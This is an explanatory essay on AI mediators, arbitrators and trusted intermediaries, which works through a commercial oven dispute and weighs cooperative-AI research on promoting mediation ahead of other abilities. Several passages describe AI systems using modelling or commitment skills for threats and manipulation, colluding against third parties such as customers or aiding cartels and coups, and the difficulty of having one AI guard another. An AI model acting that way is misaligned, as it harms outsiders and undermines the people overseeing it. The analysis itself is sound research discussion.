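# AI mediators and trusted intermediaries: the case for promoting them and the case against

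## What mediators, arbitrators and trusted intermediaries do

A mediator is a third party that helps people or organisations in a dispute reach a settlement, which each of them remains free to refuse. An arbitrator is a third party whose decision binds the parties because they agreed beforehand to accept it. Both are kinds of trusted intermediary, a third party that several others rely on to hold information, vouch, decide or act honestly. Other examples are the agent who keeps a house buyer's deposit until the sale completes and a credit card company. AI systems can fill some of these roles, and some researchers have tentatively suggested that AI mediators may be worth developing ahead of other uses of AI. The merits of that idea depend largely on how much authority such a system would have. Human intermediaries already work at four levels of authority, all of which can come into play in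 a small commercial dispute: they help the parties talk, propose terms, decide, or enforce a decision.

An industrial bakery orders an oven, which arrives six weeks late. The bakery withholds the last 100,000 euros of the price to cover its lost sales. The oven maker wants full payment and blames the delay on the bakery, which changed the specification halfway through.

### From talk to enforcement

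The mildest step is to hire a facilitative mediator, who helps the two firms negotiate and offers no view on who is right. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that states can adopt. In its model law on mediation, UNCITRAL (2018) defines the mediator as a person whom the parties ask for help and who has no authority to impose a solution.

The mediator still learns a great deal. According to UNCITRAL's (2021) notes for practitioners, each side usually sends her a short paper on the history of the dispute and what it hopes to get, and she then meets the two sides together, separately, or in a mix of the two. Alone with her, the bakery's director may admit that the lost sales were smaller than the bakery claims. Under the model law, she may pass on the substance of what one side tells her unless that side told her on condition that she keep it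 secret. The oven maker also cannot use the admission as evidence in a later court case, so the bakery risks little by being candid. The mediator controls the conversation. Unless the firms have agreed on a procedure, she sets the order of business, and she decides whom to see alone, for how long, and how to word one side's position when she presents it to the other. The firms can refuse any term she brings them, and either can end the mediation by declaring it over.

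If the firms get nowhere by talking and ask the mediator what she thinks, she becomes an evaluative mediator by answering. According to the law-firm guide *A Mediator's Style Can Make a Difference*, such a mediator may give an opinion of the case, suggest an outcome or predict how a court might rule. She might tell both firms that a judge would probably give the oven maker about half, and propose 50,000 euros. The guide credits the law professor Leonard Riskin with bringing the debate over the two styles into focus in 1996. UNCITRAL's model law allows her to make proposals at any stage, while its notes refer to her recommending terms if the parties ask. Many mediators change style partway through a case.

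The mediator has much the same information as before, but more influence. When a respected neutral proposes a figure, the argument tends to center on it, and a firm that rejects it has to consider that she may be right about how the judge would rule. The firms can still refuse until they sign. After that, the settlement binds them and a court can enforce it. Under the model law, a court may decline to enforce an international settlement if the mediator either seriously breached the standards of her job or concealed circumstances that cast doubt on her impartiality, and the party resisting enforcement would not otherwise have signed.

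The firms may instead want a decision, and their purchase contract may already provide for one. Under UNCITRAL's *Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration*, a clause in the contract can commit them to arbitrate future disputes. If the bakery sues anyway and the oven maker asks for arbitration in time, the court must refer them to it unless the agreement is void or unworkable.

An arbitrator learns less than a mediator does about what each firm would secretly accept, because anything one firm gives her must also go to the other. She hears what they can argue and prove, and then she decides the result. She rules on which evidence counts and how much, and if the bakery misses the hearing without good cause, she can proceed and decide on the evidence she has. The firms can challenge her if there are justifiable doubts about her impartiality. Once she has made her award, the loser has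 three months to ask a court to set it aside. The grounds concern the validity of the agreement, the fairness and regularity of the procedure, the limits of what the parties submitted, and public policy, but they do not include a plain mistake about who caused the delay. UNCITRAL's mediation law keeps the roles of mediator and arbitrator separate unless the parties agree otherwise, since a director who had admitted a weakness to a mediator in private would not want the same person to decide the case.

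The bakery might still not pay what the award orders. Enforcement means carrying out a decision against a party that resists it, for example by seizing assets or releasing money from an account that a third party holds. Arbitrators seldom have the means to do this, so the oven maker takes the award to a court. The court must treat the award as binding and enforce it, subject to a few exceptions much like the grounds for setting it aside. It needs to learn very little about the case, because it reads the award and does not rehear the dispute about the specification. Unless an exception applies, the court can use its power over the bakery's property to enforce the award without the bakery's consent.

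Commercial law thus gives the last two powers to different parties, a private arbitrator and a public court. The work itself doesn't require this separation. The firms could have paid the disputed 100,000 euros to an escrow agent, who holds money for others until certain conditions are met, and told the same agent to settle the dispute. The agent would then decide the dispute and pay out the money in a single act, before either firm could take its objections to a judge.

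Parties can consent to using an intermediary (consent to enter) and to the particular result (consent to the outcome). A mediated settlement always requires consent to the outcome. The parties have usually consented to enter as well, although a statute or a court sometimes requires them to mediate. Arbitration requires only consent to enter, which a firm may give years before anybody knows what the dispute will be about. How much weight that early consent deserves depends on what the firm could foresee when it signed and whether it could have done business without signing.

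### Why sensible parties fail to agree

On the face of it, sensible parties should settle their disputes before they reach a court. Suppose a trial would cost each firm 20,000 euros in fees, and both expect the judge to award the oven maker 50,000 of the 100,000 euros. After fees, a trial would leave the oven maker with 30,000 euros and cost the bakery 70,000. Both would be better off if the bakery paid any amount between those two figures. The 40,000 euro gap is the total they would save in legal fees.

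The same puzzle arises with states, which could in principle divide what they are fighting over and avoid war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things can keep rational leaders from reaching it. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to make a credible promise to keep the bargain. He noted that his account of private information exactly parallels economists' work on lawsuits, so the oven example can illustrate it.

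Only the oven maker knows what is in its production records. If they show that the bakery's changes caused the delay, a judge would award the oven maker 80,000 euros; if they show that a foreman lost the order, 20,000. The bakery thinks the two equally likely. It could ask, but an oven maker with bad records has every reason to answer as confidently as one with good records. The bakery can make one final offer. An offer of 60,000 euros would certainly settle the dispute, because even an oven maker with good records would get only that much from a trial after paying 20,000 in fees. An oven maker with bad records would get nothing after fees, so it would accept a token offer of a few euros. One with good records would refuse and go to trial, and the bakery would pay 80,000 plus its own fees of 20,000. The token offer therefore costs the bakery about 50,000 euros on average, which is less than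 60,000, so the bakery makes the token offer. Half the time, the two firms then spend a total of 40,000 euros in fees on a trial neither wanted.

Nobody in this story has made a mistake or acted out of spite. The bakery faces what the political scientist Powell (2006) describes as a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer is more likely to avert the fight but leaves the bakery with less. A third party whom both firms trusted could help by looking at the records and reporting honestly on them, but the oven maker might not show her the right ones.

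Promises can fail even when both sides have all the relevant information. Suppose the firms do settle, with the bakery agreeing to pay in instalments and the oven maker agreeing to service the oven free of charge for two years. Each firm would save money by quietly doing less than it promised. Game theorists call this the commitment problem and study it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (here, to keep the promise) or to defect (to break it). *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI language models behave in such games, uses the following payoffs. The bakery's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

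| | Oven maker keeps its promise | Oven maker breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery keeps its promise** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bakery breaks its promise** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the oven maker keeps its promise, the bakery gets 3 by breaking its own and 2 by keeping it. If the oven maker breaks its promise, the bakery gets 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. Either way, the bakery gets more by breaking its promise. The same is true of the oven maker, so both break their promises and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each by keeping them. Keeping a promise leaves a player with 1 less and gives the other player 2 more, so each wants the other to keep its promise.

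*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that better understanding or communication would not help the players, because they already have complete information. A conditional commitment would help. If the bakery could bind itself to keep its promise if and only if the oven maker does, the oven maker would get 2 by keeping its word and 1 by breaking it, so it would keep its word. A contract with a penalty greater than 1 also works, because keeping the promise is then the better choice whatever the other firm does. This holds only if somebody will collect the penalty, so the parties need enforcement or a substitute for it. The prospect of future orders can sometimes be that substitute, since a firm that cheats today may lose the next contract.

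The move from 1, 1 to 2, 2 is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one of the parties counted better off and none of them worse off. The move from 1, 1 to 3, 0 is not, even though the total rises from 2 to 3, because one firm loses. Whether a change qualifies depends on who is counted. If two bakeries agree to raise the price of bread, the change is a Pareto improvement when only the bakeries are counted, but not when their customers are included.

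### The game theorist's mediator

Game theorists also use the word "mediator". Their delegated mediator is a third party that chooses actions for the players who hand their choice to it. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues study, each player can either act as usual or delegate. The mediator sees who has delegated and picks an action for each of those players, following a plan that everybody has seen in advance. Because the plan can depend on who has delegated, the mediator can make cooperation a rational choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their everyday example is traffic, where a navigation system presumably coordinates the drivers who let it choose their route, while the rest drive as they please.

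A mediator in the legal sense holds confidential information and can influence the parties, but cannot act for them. A delegated mediator acts for the players who delegate to it, and may have no confidential information at all. Its authority is closer to an arbitrator's, because a player only consents to enter and the mediator does the rest. Unlike an arbitrator, it has no power over a player who stays out, and its plan is public, so players can work out beforehand what it will do in each case. Parties who sign an arbitration clause cannot know the award in advance. Because a delegated mediator makes the moves itself, a theorem about it is weak evidence about an AI system that only offers advice.

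### Choosing which abilities to advance

A cooperative capability is an ability that helps agents, human or machine, reach outcomes that are better for all of them. Dafoe and colleagues divide these abilities into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions, and a mediator may use all four. Differential progress means deliberately advancing safer or protective technologies ahead of more dangerous ones. For example, a government might fund vaccines against a family of viruses before allowing riskier experiments on them. This strategy works only if someone can influence the order in which technologies arrive, and if protective technologies can advance without also advancing dangerous ones. The second condition is far from certain for cooperative capabilities. Dafoe and colleagues observe that competition between groups may be a good way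 to teach AI agents to cooperate, but that it may also teach them to coerce.

Researchers expected AI systems to act for people in more and more of their dealings. Much of what helps a system reach agreements, such as the ability to make credible promises, would be just as useful for making threats, so researchers began to care which AI abilities advance first. Dafoe and colleagues therefore asked whether some abilities favour cooperation over coercion, and suggested that trusted mediation may be one.

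## The case for promoting mediators ahead of other cooperative abilities

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* makes the suggestion about mediators in part of a sentence near the end, in a passage on limiting the harm that cooperative abilities might do. Dafoe and colleagues ask there whether researchers can identify abilities that are much more useful for Pareto-improving cooperation than for coercion, which they define as trying to get something from another party through threats or force.

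One candidate is skill at cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. They think it plausibly favours cooperation, because an agent can ignore a cheap-talk channel that doesn't benefit it overall. For example, an oven maker can stop reading a customer's emails if they contain only bluster. This assumes that the agent can tell whether listening benefits it. They add that other advances in communication may be especially useful for honest revelation and not for deception, and give four examples: trusted mediators, reputation systems, trusted hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. On commitment, they only raise the question of whether multilateral mechanisms such as legal contracts, which need the consent of several parties, might favour cooperation more than unilateral ones, which one party can set up alone.

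The passage contains no scores and no order of priority. Nothing in it places mediators above reputation systems or contracts.

It also doesn't mention arbitration, which Dafoe and colleagues list elsewhere in the paper as a commitment device, alongside enforcement and automated contracts. Any favourable view of arbitration has to come from their question about multilateral commitments. An arbitration clause is part of a contract, so it binds the bakery only if the bakery signs. The reason for favouring cheap talk doesn't apply to arbitration, because the loser can't ignore the award.

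### Abilities that also serve threats

Part of the case for promoting mediators first is that other cooperative abilities look more dangerous. Suppose the bakery had an AI system that was very good at modelling other firms. The system could work out what settlement the oven maker needed and offer it on the first day, or it could work out that the oven maker would run out of cash in March and stall until then. Dafoe and colleagues make the same point about communication. To deal with someone whose interests differ from its own, an agent has to learn to send messages that others take as honest and to notice when others are lying, and a blackmailer needs both of these skills too.

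Unilateral commitment has the same problem. In the earlier lawsuit, any payment between 30,000 and 70,000 euros was better for both firms than a trial. If the oven maker irrevocably commits to suing unless it gets 69,000, the bakery will pay, because going to court would cost it 70,000. Compared with a settlement at 50,000, the oven maker gains 19,000 euros and the bakery loses the same amount, so the commitment adds nothing to their combined payoff.

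The outcome is worse if both firms have the ability. Suppose the oven maker binds itself to accept no less than 69,000 euros at the same moment the bakery binds itself to pay no more than 31,000. They go to trial and spend 40,000 euros in fees, although both already knew what the judge would probably decide.

A contract can't easily do this. The oven maker could write one that obliges it to sue for anything under 69,000, but if the contract also needs the bakery's signature, the bakery will refuse to sign. That is the best reason to think multilateral commitments are safer.

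The worry about commitment persists in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what could go wrong when many AI systems interact. The survey describes the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use, meaning it can serve good or harmful ends. Commitments can make a system more trustworthy, for instance by binding it to erase private information, but they can also enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave no way to back out when the stakes are high.

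Unilateral and multilateral commitments are harder to separate than the example suggests. Dafoe and colleagues point out that several one-sided promises can add up to a joint agreement. For example, some American states have each committed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have done the same. The conditional commitment that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma is also one-sided. A funder who avoided all work on unilateral commitment would therefore give up some useful tools.

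### The argument from consent

Dafoe and colleagues don't set out a full argument for mediators, but their remarks supply most of one. With the gaps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has to use a mediator.
2. A party that dislikes a proposal can refuse it.
3. The parties gain the ability together, because a mediator is of little use unless both sides trust her.
4. A trusted mediator gives little help to a party that wants to make threats.
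5. So better mediators should produce more good agreements without adding much to anyone's power to coerce. Better modelling of other minds and better unilateral commitment would add to both.

The first two premises matter most, because together they limit the damage a bad mediator can do. If the firms know what a trial would bring them, the oven maker won't sign for less than 30,000 euros and the bakery won't sign for more than 70,000. A biased mediator can push the figure up or down within that range, but neither firm will be worse off than it would have been in court. The bakery has no comparable protection against an opponent that has learned when the bakery will run out of cash.

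But the limit depends on what the firms believe. If an evaluative mediator persuades the oven maker that a judge would award it only 25,000, the oven maker will settle for anything above 5,000, even though it is still free to refuse.

The third premise separates mediation from most other bargaining advantages. One firm can buy a better lawyer or a better model of its opponent and keep the benefit to itself, but a mediator whom only the bakery trusts can't carry a believable message to the oven maker. The two firms may still gain unequally, since a firm that uses the same mediator every month may learn to get more out of her than one that meets her once.

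The earlier problem with the production records, which led the bakery to make a token offer and risk a trial, illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose both firms trust a mediator to read the records and report honestly. When the records are good, the bakery offers 60,000 euros and the oven maker accepts. When they are bad, the bakery makes its token offer as before. The bakery's average cost falls from about 50,000 euros to about 30,000, and the oven maker gets the same amount as it would without the mediator. An oven maker with bad records can't use the mediator to bluff, so she helps honest revelation and not deception.

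That result needs a mediator who sees the right records, reports them truthfully and tells the bakery nothing else. A mediator who revealed the state of the oven maker's finances would give the bakery the very knowledge that makes better modelling of other firms dangerous.

An AI mediator has to understand both parties well and word its proposals persuasively, and a model trained to do that could also do it on behalf of one side. The consent argument is about the role of mediator, so it supports funding the parts specific to that role, such as confidentiality rules, ways to check honesty, and procedures that both sides accept. It gives much weaker support to making the underlying model better at reading people.

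The first premise and probably the third hold for arbitration, but the second does not, so a firm's protection depends on the consent it gave when it signed the arbitration clause. If the firm's only supplier includes that clause in its standard terms, even the first premise is doubtful.

### Whether more cooperation is good for everyone

Dafoe and colleagues also propose a baseline for cooperative abilities in general, including mediation, which they call the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial. Under this hypothesis, if people and machines become much better at cooperating and the gains spread widely, the overall effect on welfare tends to be good.

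Part of their argument for it is nearly true by definition, since successful cooperation benefits the cooperators and harm to anyone else is a second-order effect. The definition doesn't limit how large that harm can be. They find it plausible that the direct gains will often outweigh the harm when the ability is widespread, but they say this depends on the social context and call it an important open question.

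They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out if everybody makes them, much as the balance of skill between chess players stays about the same when they all train. Gains in cooperative skill add up, because good cooperators benefit from dealing with each other. They think this argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one agent to another, but they expect deterrence to restrain destructive threats too, and they cite the caution that leaders with nuclear weapons have shown towards each other. The two firms that bound themselves to incompatible demands are a small counterexample, since they gained the same coercive ability at the same time and lost 40,000 euros. The nuclear record is more encouraging, but it is a single case and covers a fairly short period.

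Dafoe and colleagues' last argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities, states and global trade. But they also say that competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions. States grew by conquest as well as by agreement, and it is hard to tell from the record what greater cooperative skill alone would have done.

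If the hypothesis is right, the order in which abilities arrive matters less, because even dual-use abilities do good on balance once everybody has them. Putting mediators first is more important if the hypothesis is wrong, or if one company or government gets the dual-use abilities years before anyone else.

The same paper contains warnings that apply directly to mediators. Better cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. Criminals cooperate through cryptocurrencies, the dark web and their reputation systems, and bidders at an auction can agree to keep the price low. Dafoe and colleagues also cite work suggesting that pricing software may raise the risk of collusion between firms. The paper thus describes reputation systems both as a possible aid to honesty and as a help to criminals, and there is no obvious reason why trusted mediators should be different. All four premises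 of the consent argument could be true of a mediator who helps two gangs divide a city between them without asking its residents. The gangs came freely, either could have refused, both gained, and the mediator may well have prevented some threats.

The largest gap in the argument is that it deals only with coercion between the parties. A mediator can meet the argument's requirements completely while helping the parties exploit someone else.

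Coercion also has legitimate uses, which complicates the comparison. Dafoe and colleagues note that even the legal contracts they tentatively favour rely on the threat of punishment.

### What the field did with the suggestion

The paper by Dafoe and colleagues led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a $15 million charity. Dafoe and his co-author Thore Graepel are trustees, and three other co-authors are advisors, so the foundation's choices give some indication of how the idea fared among the people who proposed it.

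The Cooperative AI Foundation kept the general aim of advancing safer abilities before riskier ones. In March 2022 it hosted *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a seminar by the researchers Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin. They argued that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use. Their examples of dual-use skills were understanding other agents, which helps with manipulation, and making commitments, which helps with threats. They said that knowing whether research is making this kind of progress requires defining and measuring it, and they presented what they called early-stage work on doing so. Their abstract doesn't name any safe abilities or mention mediators.

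The Foundation adopted much the same definition for its funding. It wants abilities that raise welfare in a wide range of settings to advance faster than abilities that also help with deception, manipulation or disempowering others. Its call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating what AI systems can do and tend to do when cooperation is at stake. Tools for negotiation and conflict resolution have a separate funding area, described in the Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*. Applicants there have to explain what they count as a beneficial outcome, and the Foundation is unlikely to fund anything the private sector would build anyway. Mediators would fit this area, but the description doesn't single them out.

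Elsewhere, the Cooperative AI Foundation mentions mediators favourably but with some caution. Its account of a retreat, published in October 2025, lists language-model mediators among the notable proposals for helping people find consensus. It also warns that such systems might influence decisions through biases in their training data, and recommends starting with low-stakes uses. The Foundation's teaching material, *Cooperative Infrastructure*, includes a reading on a mediator that optimises social welfare, alongside a caution that whoever controls such a system may not want to promote cooperation.

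Others have been more direct. A call for proposals from a different funder, *Foresight Institute AI Safety RFPs in Automation Security*, lists AI for negotiation and mediation and asks for concrete demonstrations. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue that ecosystems of AI agents should have mediators to promote social welfare, because designers who each build the best agent for their own client can contribute to a result that is bad for all of them. Their argument supports the usefulness of mediators but doesn't address whether mediation is safer to develop than other cooperative abilities.

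### Whether anyone has measured the difference

Several groups have since built tests of cooperation. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the strategy board game Diplomacy so that skilled play depends more on cooperation among all the players than on betrayal or on deals at others' expense. Its designers had differential progress in mind, but they score how well a model plays and don't separate the effects of abilities such as understanding and commitment. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) measures how well an agent takes up chances for mutual gain with different partners in different settings. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method to infer AI agents' ability profiles from their results in a cooperation contest. These profiles describe what the agents can do, but an agent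 that reads others well might use that skill either to cooperate with them or to exploit them.

The CoopEval experiments, summarised in Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, come closest to a ranking. Six language models played each other in social dilemmas like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the score was 0 if everyone defected and 1 if they reached the cooperative outcome. Without any help they averaged 0.072. Showing players each other's past behaviour raised the score to 0.321 at best, and repeating the game raised it to 0.587. A delegated mediator raised it to 0.695, and contracts that let players pay one another depending on what they did, to 0.801.

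These figures suggest that mediation and contracts work well for agents that want to cooperate if it's safe. The figures concern mediators that act for the players, and they measure how much cooperation each mechanism produced. There is no comparable figure for how much each mechanism would help a player who wanted to threaten the others. Tewolde calls the ranking a starting point, since other versions of the same mechanisms might do better or worse. He also warns that more cooperation isn't inherently safer, and says his group is now studying whether the mechanisms make it easier to collude against third parties.

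To answer the question from 2020, researchers would need to measure how much each ability helps agents reach agreements that benefit everyone and how much it helps them extract concessions by threat. Work on the second measurement has only recently begun. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor for a project in 2025 and 2026 on how to measure the coercive abilities of AI systems. No later study appears to have compared the two measurements across abilities. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which describes one of the foundation's funding areas, still invites research on how far the beneficial abilities can be developed separately.

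## Two more cautious views: choose the design, or avoid the intermediary

Without measurements, funders have to decide about mediators on other grounds. Some writers would judge each design separately and back only those that look hard to abuse. Others see relying on any third party as a weakness and would try to do without one.

### Backing selected designs

Forethought, a research organisation, takes the selective approach in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of a series that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*. Forethought calls speeding up coordination tools in general "somewhat fraught", and uses "defence-favoured" to mean versions that builders choose with the possible harms in mind. Three of the designs in the sketches put an AI system between parties who don't fully trust each other.

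One is a neutral mediator for negotiations. The bakery and the oven maker would each have an AI delegate, a system that negotiates for one party. The bakery's director would tell his delegate frankly what he wants, and the two delegates would negotiate through a separate mediator. The mediator would hear private information from both sides without passing it on, then look for and propose deals that both would like, which the firms could still refuse. A trusted organisation would run the mediator, or, if the stakes were high, cryptography and published code would replace some of that trust. Forethought accepts that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, because preventing this entirely would mean giving up many good deals. It hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile, or at least to make it hard to tell when it would be.

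Its AI arbitrator would have more authority. The firms would put a standard clause in their purchase contract, and the system would settle any dispute by collecting evidence from each side in private, weighing the main points of view and giving detailed reasons. If this were cheap enough, firms could make deals they now avoid because a dispute might cost too much. The loser could pay a small fee to submit more evidence and have the case reconsidered by the system, or a larger one to bring in human auditors, and could ultimately go to court. Auditors would also check a sample of decisions.

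In an optional version, the decision would release money from escrow automatically, with a small penalty for a party that had probably faked evidence. Because this combines deciding with enforcing, the loser would depend heavily on the appeal for protection. Forethought leaves open whether the money would stay in escrow until the appeal ended.

The confidential monitor is the closest match to the earlier problem with the production records. The two firms would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its question, such as what caused the delay. The auditor would read all the oven maker's records and ask for any that seemed to be missing. It would then tell both firms its answer and how sure it was that it had seen the real records, and delete its copy. The other firm would get an honest answer without learning that the oven maker was short of cash. Forethought considers this technically difficult.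 One prototype it suggests would try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one.

Forethought thinks the other two designs also face obstacles, because nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiation needs or the level of neutrality that the full version of the arbitrator needs. It suggests starting small. Colleagues could let AI systems negotiate the office thermostat setting, and an arbitration firm could run an AI arbitrator alongside a human one, with only the human's decision counting. The second trial would be particularly useful because it would show, before anyone's money depended on the AI, how often the two arbitrators disagree.

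### Why build them at all

Forethought expects large gains from better coordination because people miss many good trades, states fight wars that hurt both sides, and small groups exploit large ones that can't organise. It also thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for developing powerful AI safely, because developers who can't rely on each other to be careful will feel pressure to race.

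Its other main reason is that somebody will almost certainly build these tools anyway. Careful people who start early could influence which versions appear, how seriously their builders take the risks, and how widely the benefits spread. A Cooperative AI Foundation employee reasons similarly about cooperative abilities in a personal post, *Cooperative AI*. The writer first thought the list of abilities sounded dangerous, and still thinks so, but expects others to develop them regardless.

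Forethought fears that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against everybody else, and that a small group could use them to plot a coup. Wealthy users might also benefit first, since some tools could need a lot of computing power. Forethought worries most about confidential tools. A monitor that lets the bakery rely on records it never sees could also let cartel members check that nobody had secretly cut prices. The consent argument for mediators favoured work on confidentiality, but Forethought thinks conspirators would also find confidentiality most useful. Its example of a mediation tool with little potential for misuse is facilitation done in the open.

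The claim that the tools will come anyway is also weakest for the confidential monitor. Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation and cheaper arbitration, but it doubts that commercial incentives alone will produce confidential monitoring, and it would like philanthropists and governments to help fund it. A donor who does so may create a tool that would otherwise have arrived much later, and would then bear more responsibility for its misuse. Negotiation tools will probably arrive anyway, but it is unclear whether a careful early version funded by a donor would influence the commercial products that follow.

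Forethought says it isn't yet confident which designs are best and hasn't seen a convincing analysis by anyone else. It therefore offers something closer to a research programme than a list of approved tools.

### Commitments that prevent conflict and commitments that cause it

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, is similarly selective about commitments. In its example, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. Each system could add an escape clause, promising to back down if the other had made an incompatible demand. But it may leave the clause out because its rival could read it, demand more and wait for it to back down.

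The Center on Long-Term Risk would promote what it calls safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how parties bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In one example, simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

The two firms could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose they have again bound themselves to incompatible demands, 69,000 and 31,000 euros, and are heading for a trial that would cost each of them 20,000. They could have agreed beforehand that if this happened, each would pay 1,000 euros for a private forecast of the verdict and treat it as final. Neither would then have to accept the other's idea of a fair price. If the forecast is the 50,000 they both expect, the oven maker ends up with 49,000 euros instead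 of the 30,000 a trial would have left it, and the bakery pays 51,000 instead of 70,000.

But both firms must keep bargaining as though failure still meant a trial. If the bakery stops fearing court, it will refuse demands it would once have accepted, and an oven maker that foresees this may reject the scheme. Either firm might also ask for more because a clash would do less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it is still partly unclear when each party would willingly join. It cites a 2024 proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues that rational agents will join under certain conditions, one of which is that each agent can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. Two firms can hardly verify this, though two AI systems might if they could inspect each other's programs.

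Early mistakes could also rule such schemes out. Another method in the agenda, a surrogate goal, gives an AI system an additional aim so that anyone who threatens the system will target that aim instead of its original goals. A developer who bars a system from ever changing its aims without human approval might prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human can be reached. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. So far it has found that models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

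The two sides still need a third party. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, they submit their bargaining programs to a central server at the same time. Someone has to run the server, someone has to produce the simulation or forecast, and both sides must believe the result.

### The third party as a weakness

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on contracts that software carries out, described the perfect intermediary in *The God Protocols* (1997). He imagined a deity on everybody's side who takes in each party's secrets, returns the right answer and reveals nothing else. Forethought's mediator would have much the same job. Szabo complained that people have to give this job to other people and then treat them almost as gods.

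Szabo (2001) argued in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* that a designer who assumes a trusted third party has created a weakness that somebody else must repair. He liked a suggestion by Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", in which case we would say that the bakery and the oven maker are vulnerable to their mediator.

His main evidence came from certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, one of which he had helped to build. The designers of web security took for granted that such companies would exist, but the companies turned out to be by far the most expensive part of the system. Verisign, the most popular, could charge several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security software cost a few dollars. Because every secure site needed a certificate, the authorities also gained a say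 in who could use the system. Szabo added that people who hope to become the next Visa or Verisign have a reason to recommend designs that need an intermediary. An AI company that recommends AI mediators could face the same suspicion.

Szabo objected to inventing new intermediaries, whose methods nobody has tested. He didn't want to abolish existing ones like Visa, which let strangers deal with each other, because he thought the economy depended on them. He advised designers to estimate the cost of the third party first and then to rely on it as little as possible, for instance by using mathematics or by splitting the job among several parties. If the danger was small, he thought they should leave the security hole open rather than bring in a third party. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, uses no certificate authorities, which leaves a small risk that somebody will intercept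 the first connection. Szabo knew of no case of anyone using that gap to spy on a user.

The two firms could apply the same test. An honest mediator who reads the production records saves them 20,000 euros on average. If her fee and the likely cost of her errors together exceed that, they should do without her and risk the trial.

The objection about expense may be weaker for AI, because Szabo blamed the expense mainly on staff, and an AI system could do much of their work cheaply. But lower costs wouldn't make the firms less vulnerable to whoever controls the system.

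### The third party's own interests

The sociologist Georg Simmel had already asked what a third party may want. In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological form of the Group* (1902), he examined how groups of three differ from pairs. A later book, *The social Theory of Georg Simmel*, sets out three roles for a third party. The impartial mediator or arbitrator serves the group. The *tertius gaudens*, or "rejoicing third", uses a quarrel between the other two for his own benefit. A third party who follows the maxim "divide and rule" provokes the quarrel himself.

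A rival bakery is a rejoicing third if it wins customers while the first bakery waits for its oven. So is a mediator who charges by the hour and lets the talks drag on. A mediator divides and rules if she words each firm's messages to make the firms more suspicious of each other and more dependent on her. She alone hears both sides whichever role she chooses, so the firms can't tell her role from her position.

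One response is to appoint somebody to watch the mediator. The economist Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize for work on designing rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. His *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007) takes up the Roman poet Juvenal's objection that the guards need guarding too. It separates the game that the rules describe from the "true game", in which players can also break the rules. A proof that nobody gains by changing their move usually covers only the legal moves, and it assumes that somebody will deliver the promised outcome. The delegated mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on this assumption, because its public plan makes cooperation rational only if the mediator will follow it.

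In the production records example, an oven maker with bad records would gain almost 60,000 euros if the mediator falsely reported that they were good, so it could afford a large bribe. It could offer the same bribe to an inspector who checked the mediator, and to the inspector's supervisor.

Suppose the mediator takes the bribe from half the sellers who have bad records, and the bakery knows this. When she reports good records, she is right two times out of three. The bakery will still offer 60,000 euros, because a token offer would cost it about 67,000 on average. Over many disputes it pays an average of 45,000 euros, compared with 50,000 without a mediator and 30,000 with an honest one. So the bakery does better with a mediator it knows to be corrupt than with none, and should keep using her. This is a reason not to avoid every untrustworthy intermediary, and also not to rely on consent,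 because the bakery's willingness to use her is no evidence that she is honest.

Hurwicz thought the chain of guards could end. Some rules need no guard because a physical device enforces them, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. More important, in his view, are honest people with enough power or standing to discipline the guards below them, such as judges who sincerely try to apply the constitution. He thought such people existed, though they might be rare, and that elections could help even without them. He based this on what he called "casual empiricism" about human institutions. An AI system that guards another may share its faults, particularly if both run on the same model.

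### Questions that evidence could answer

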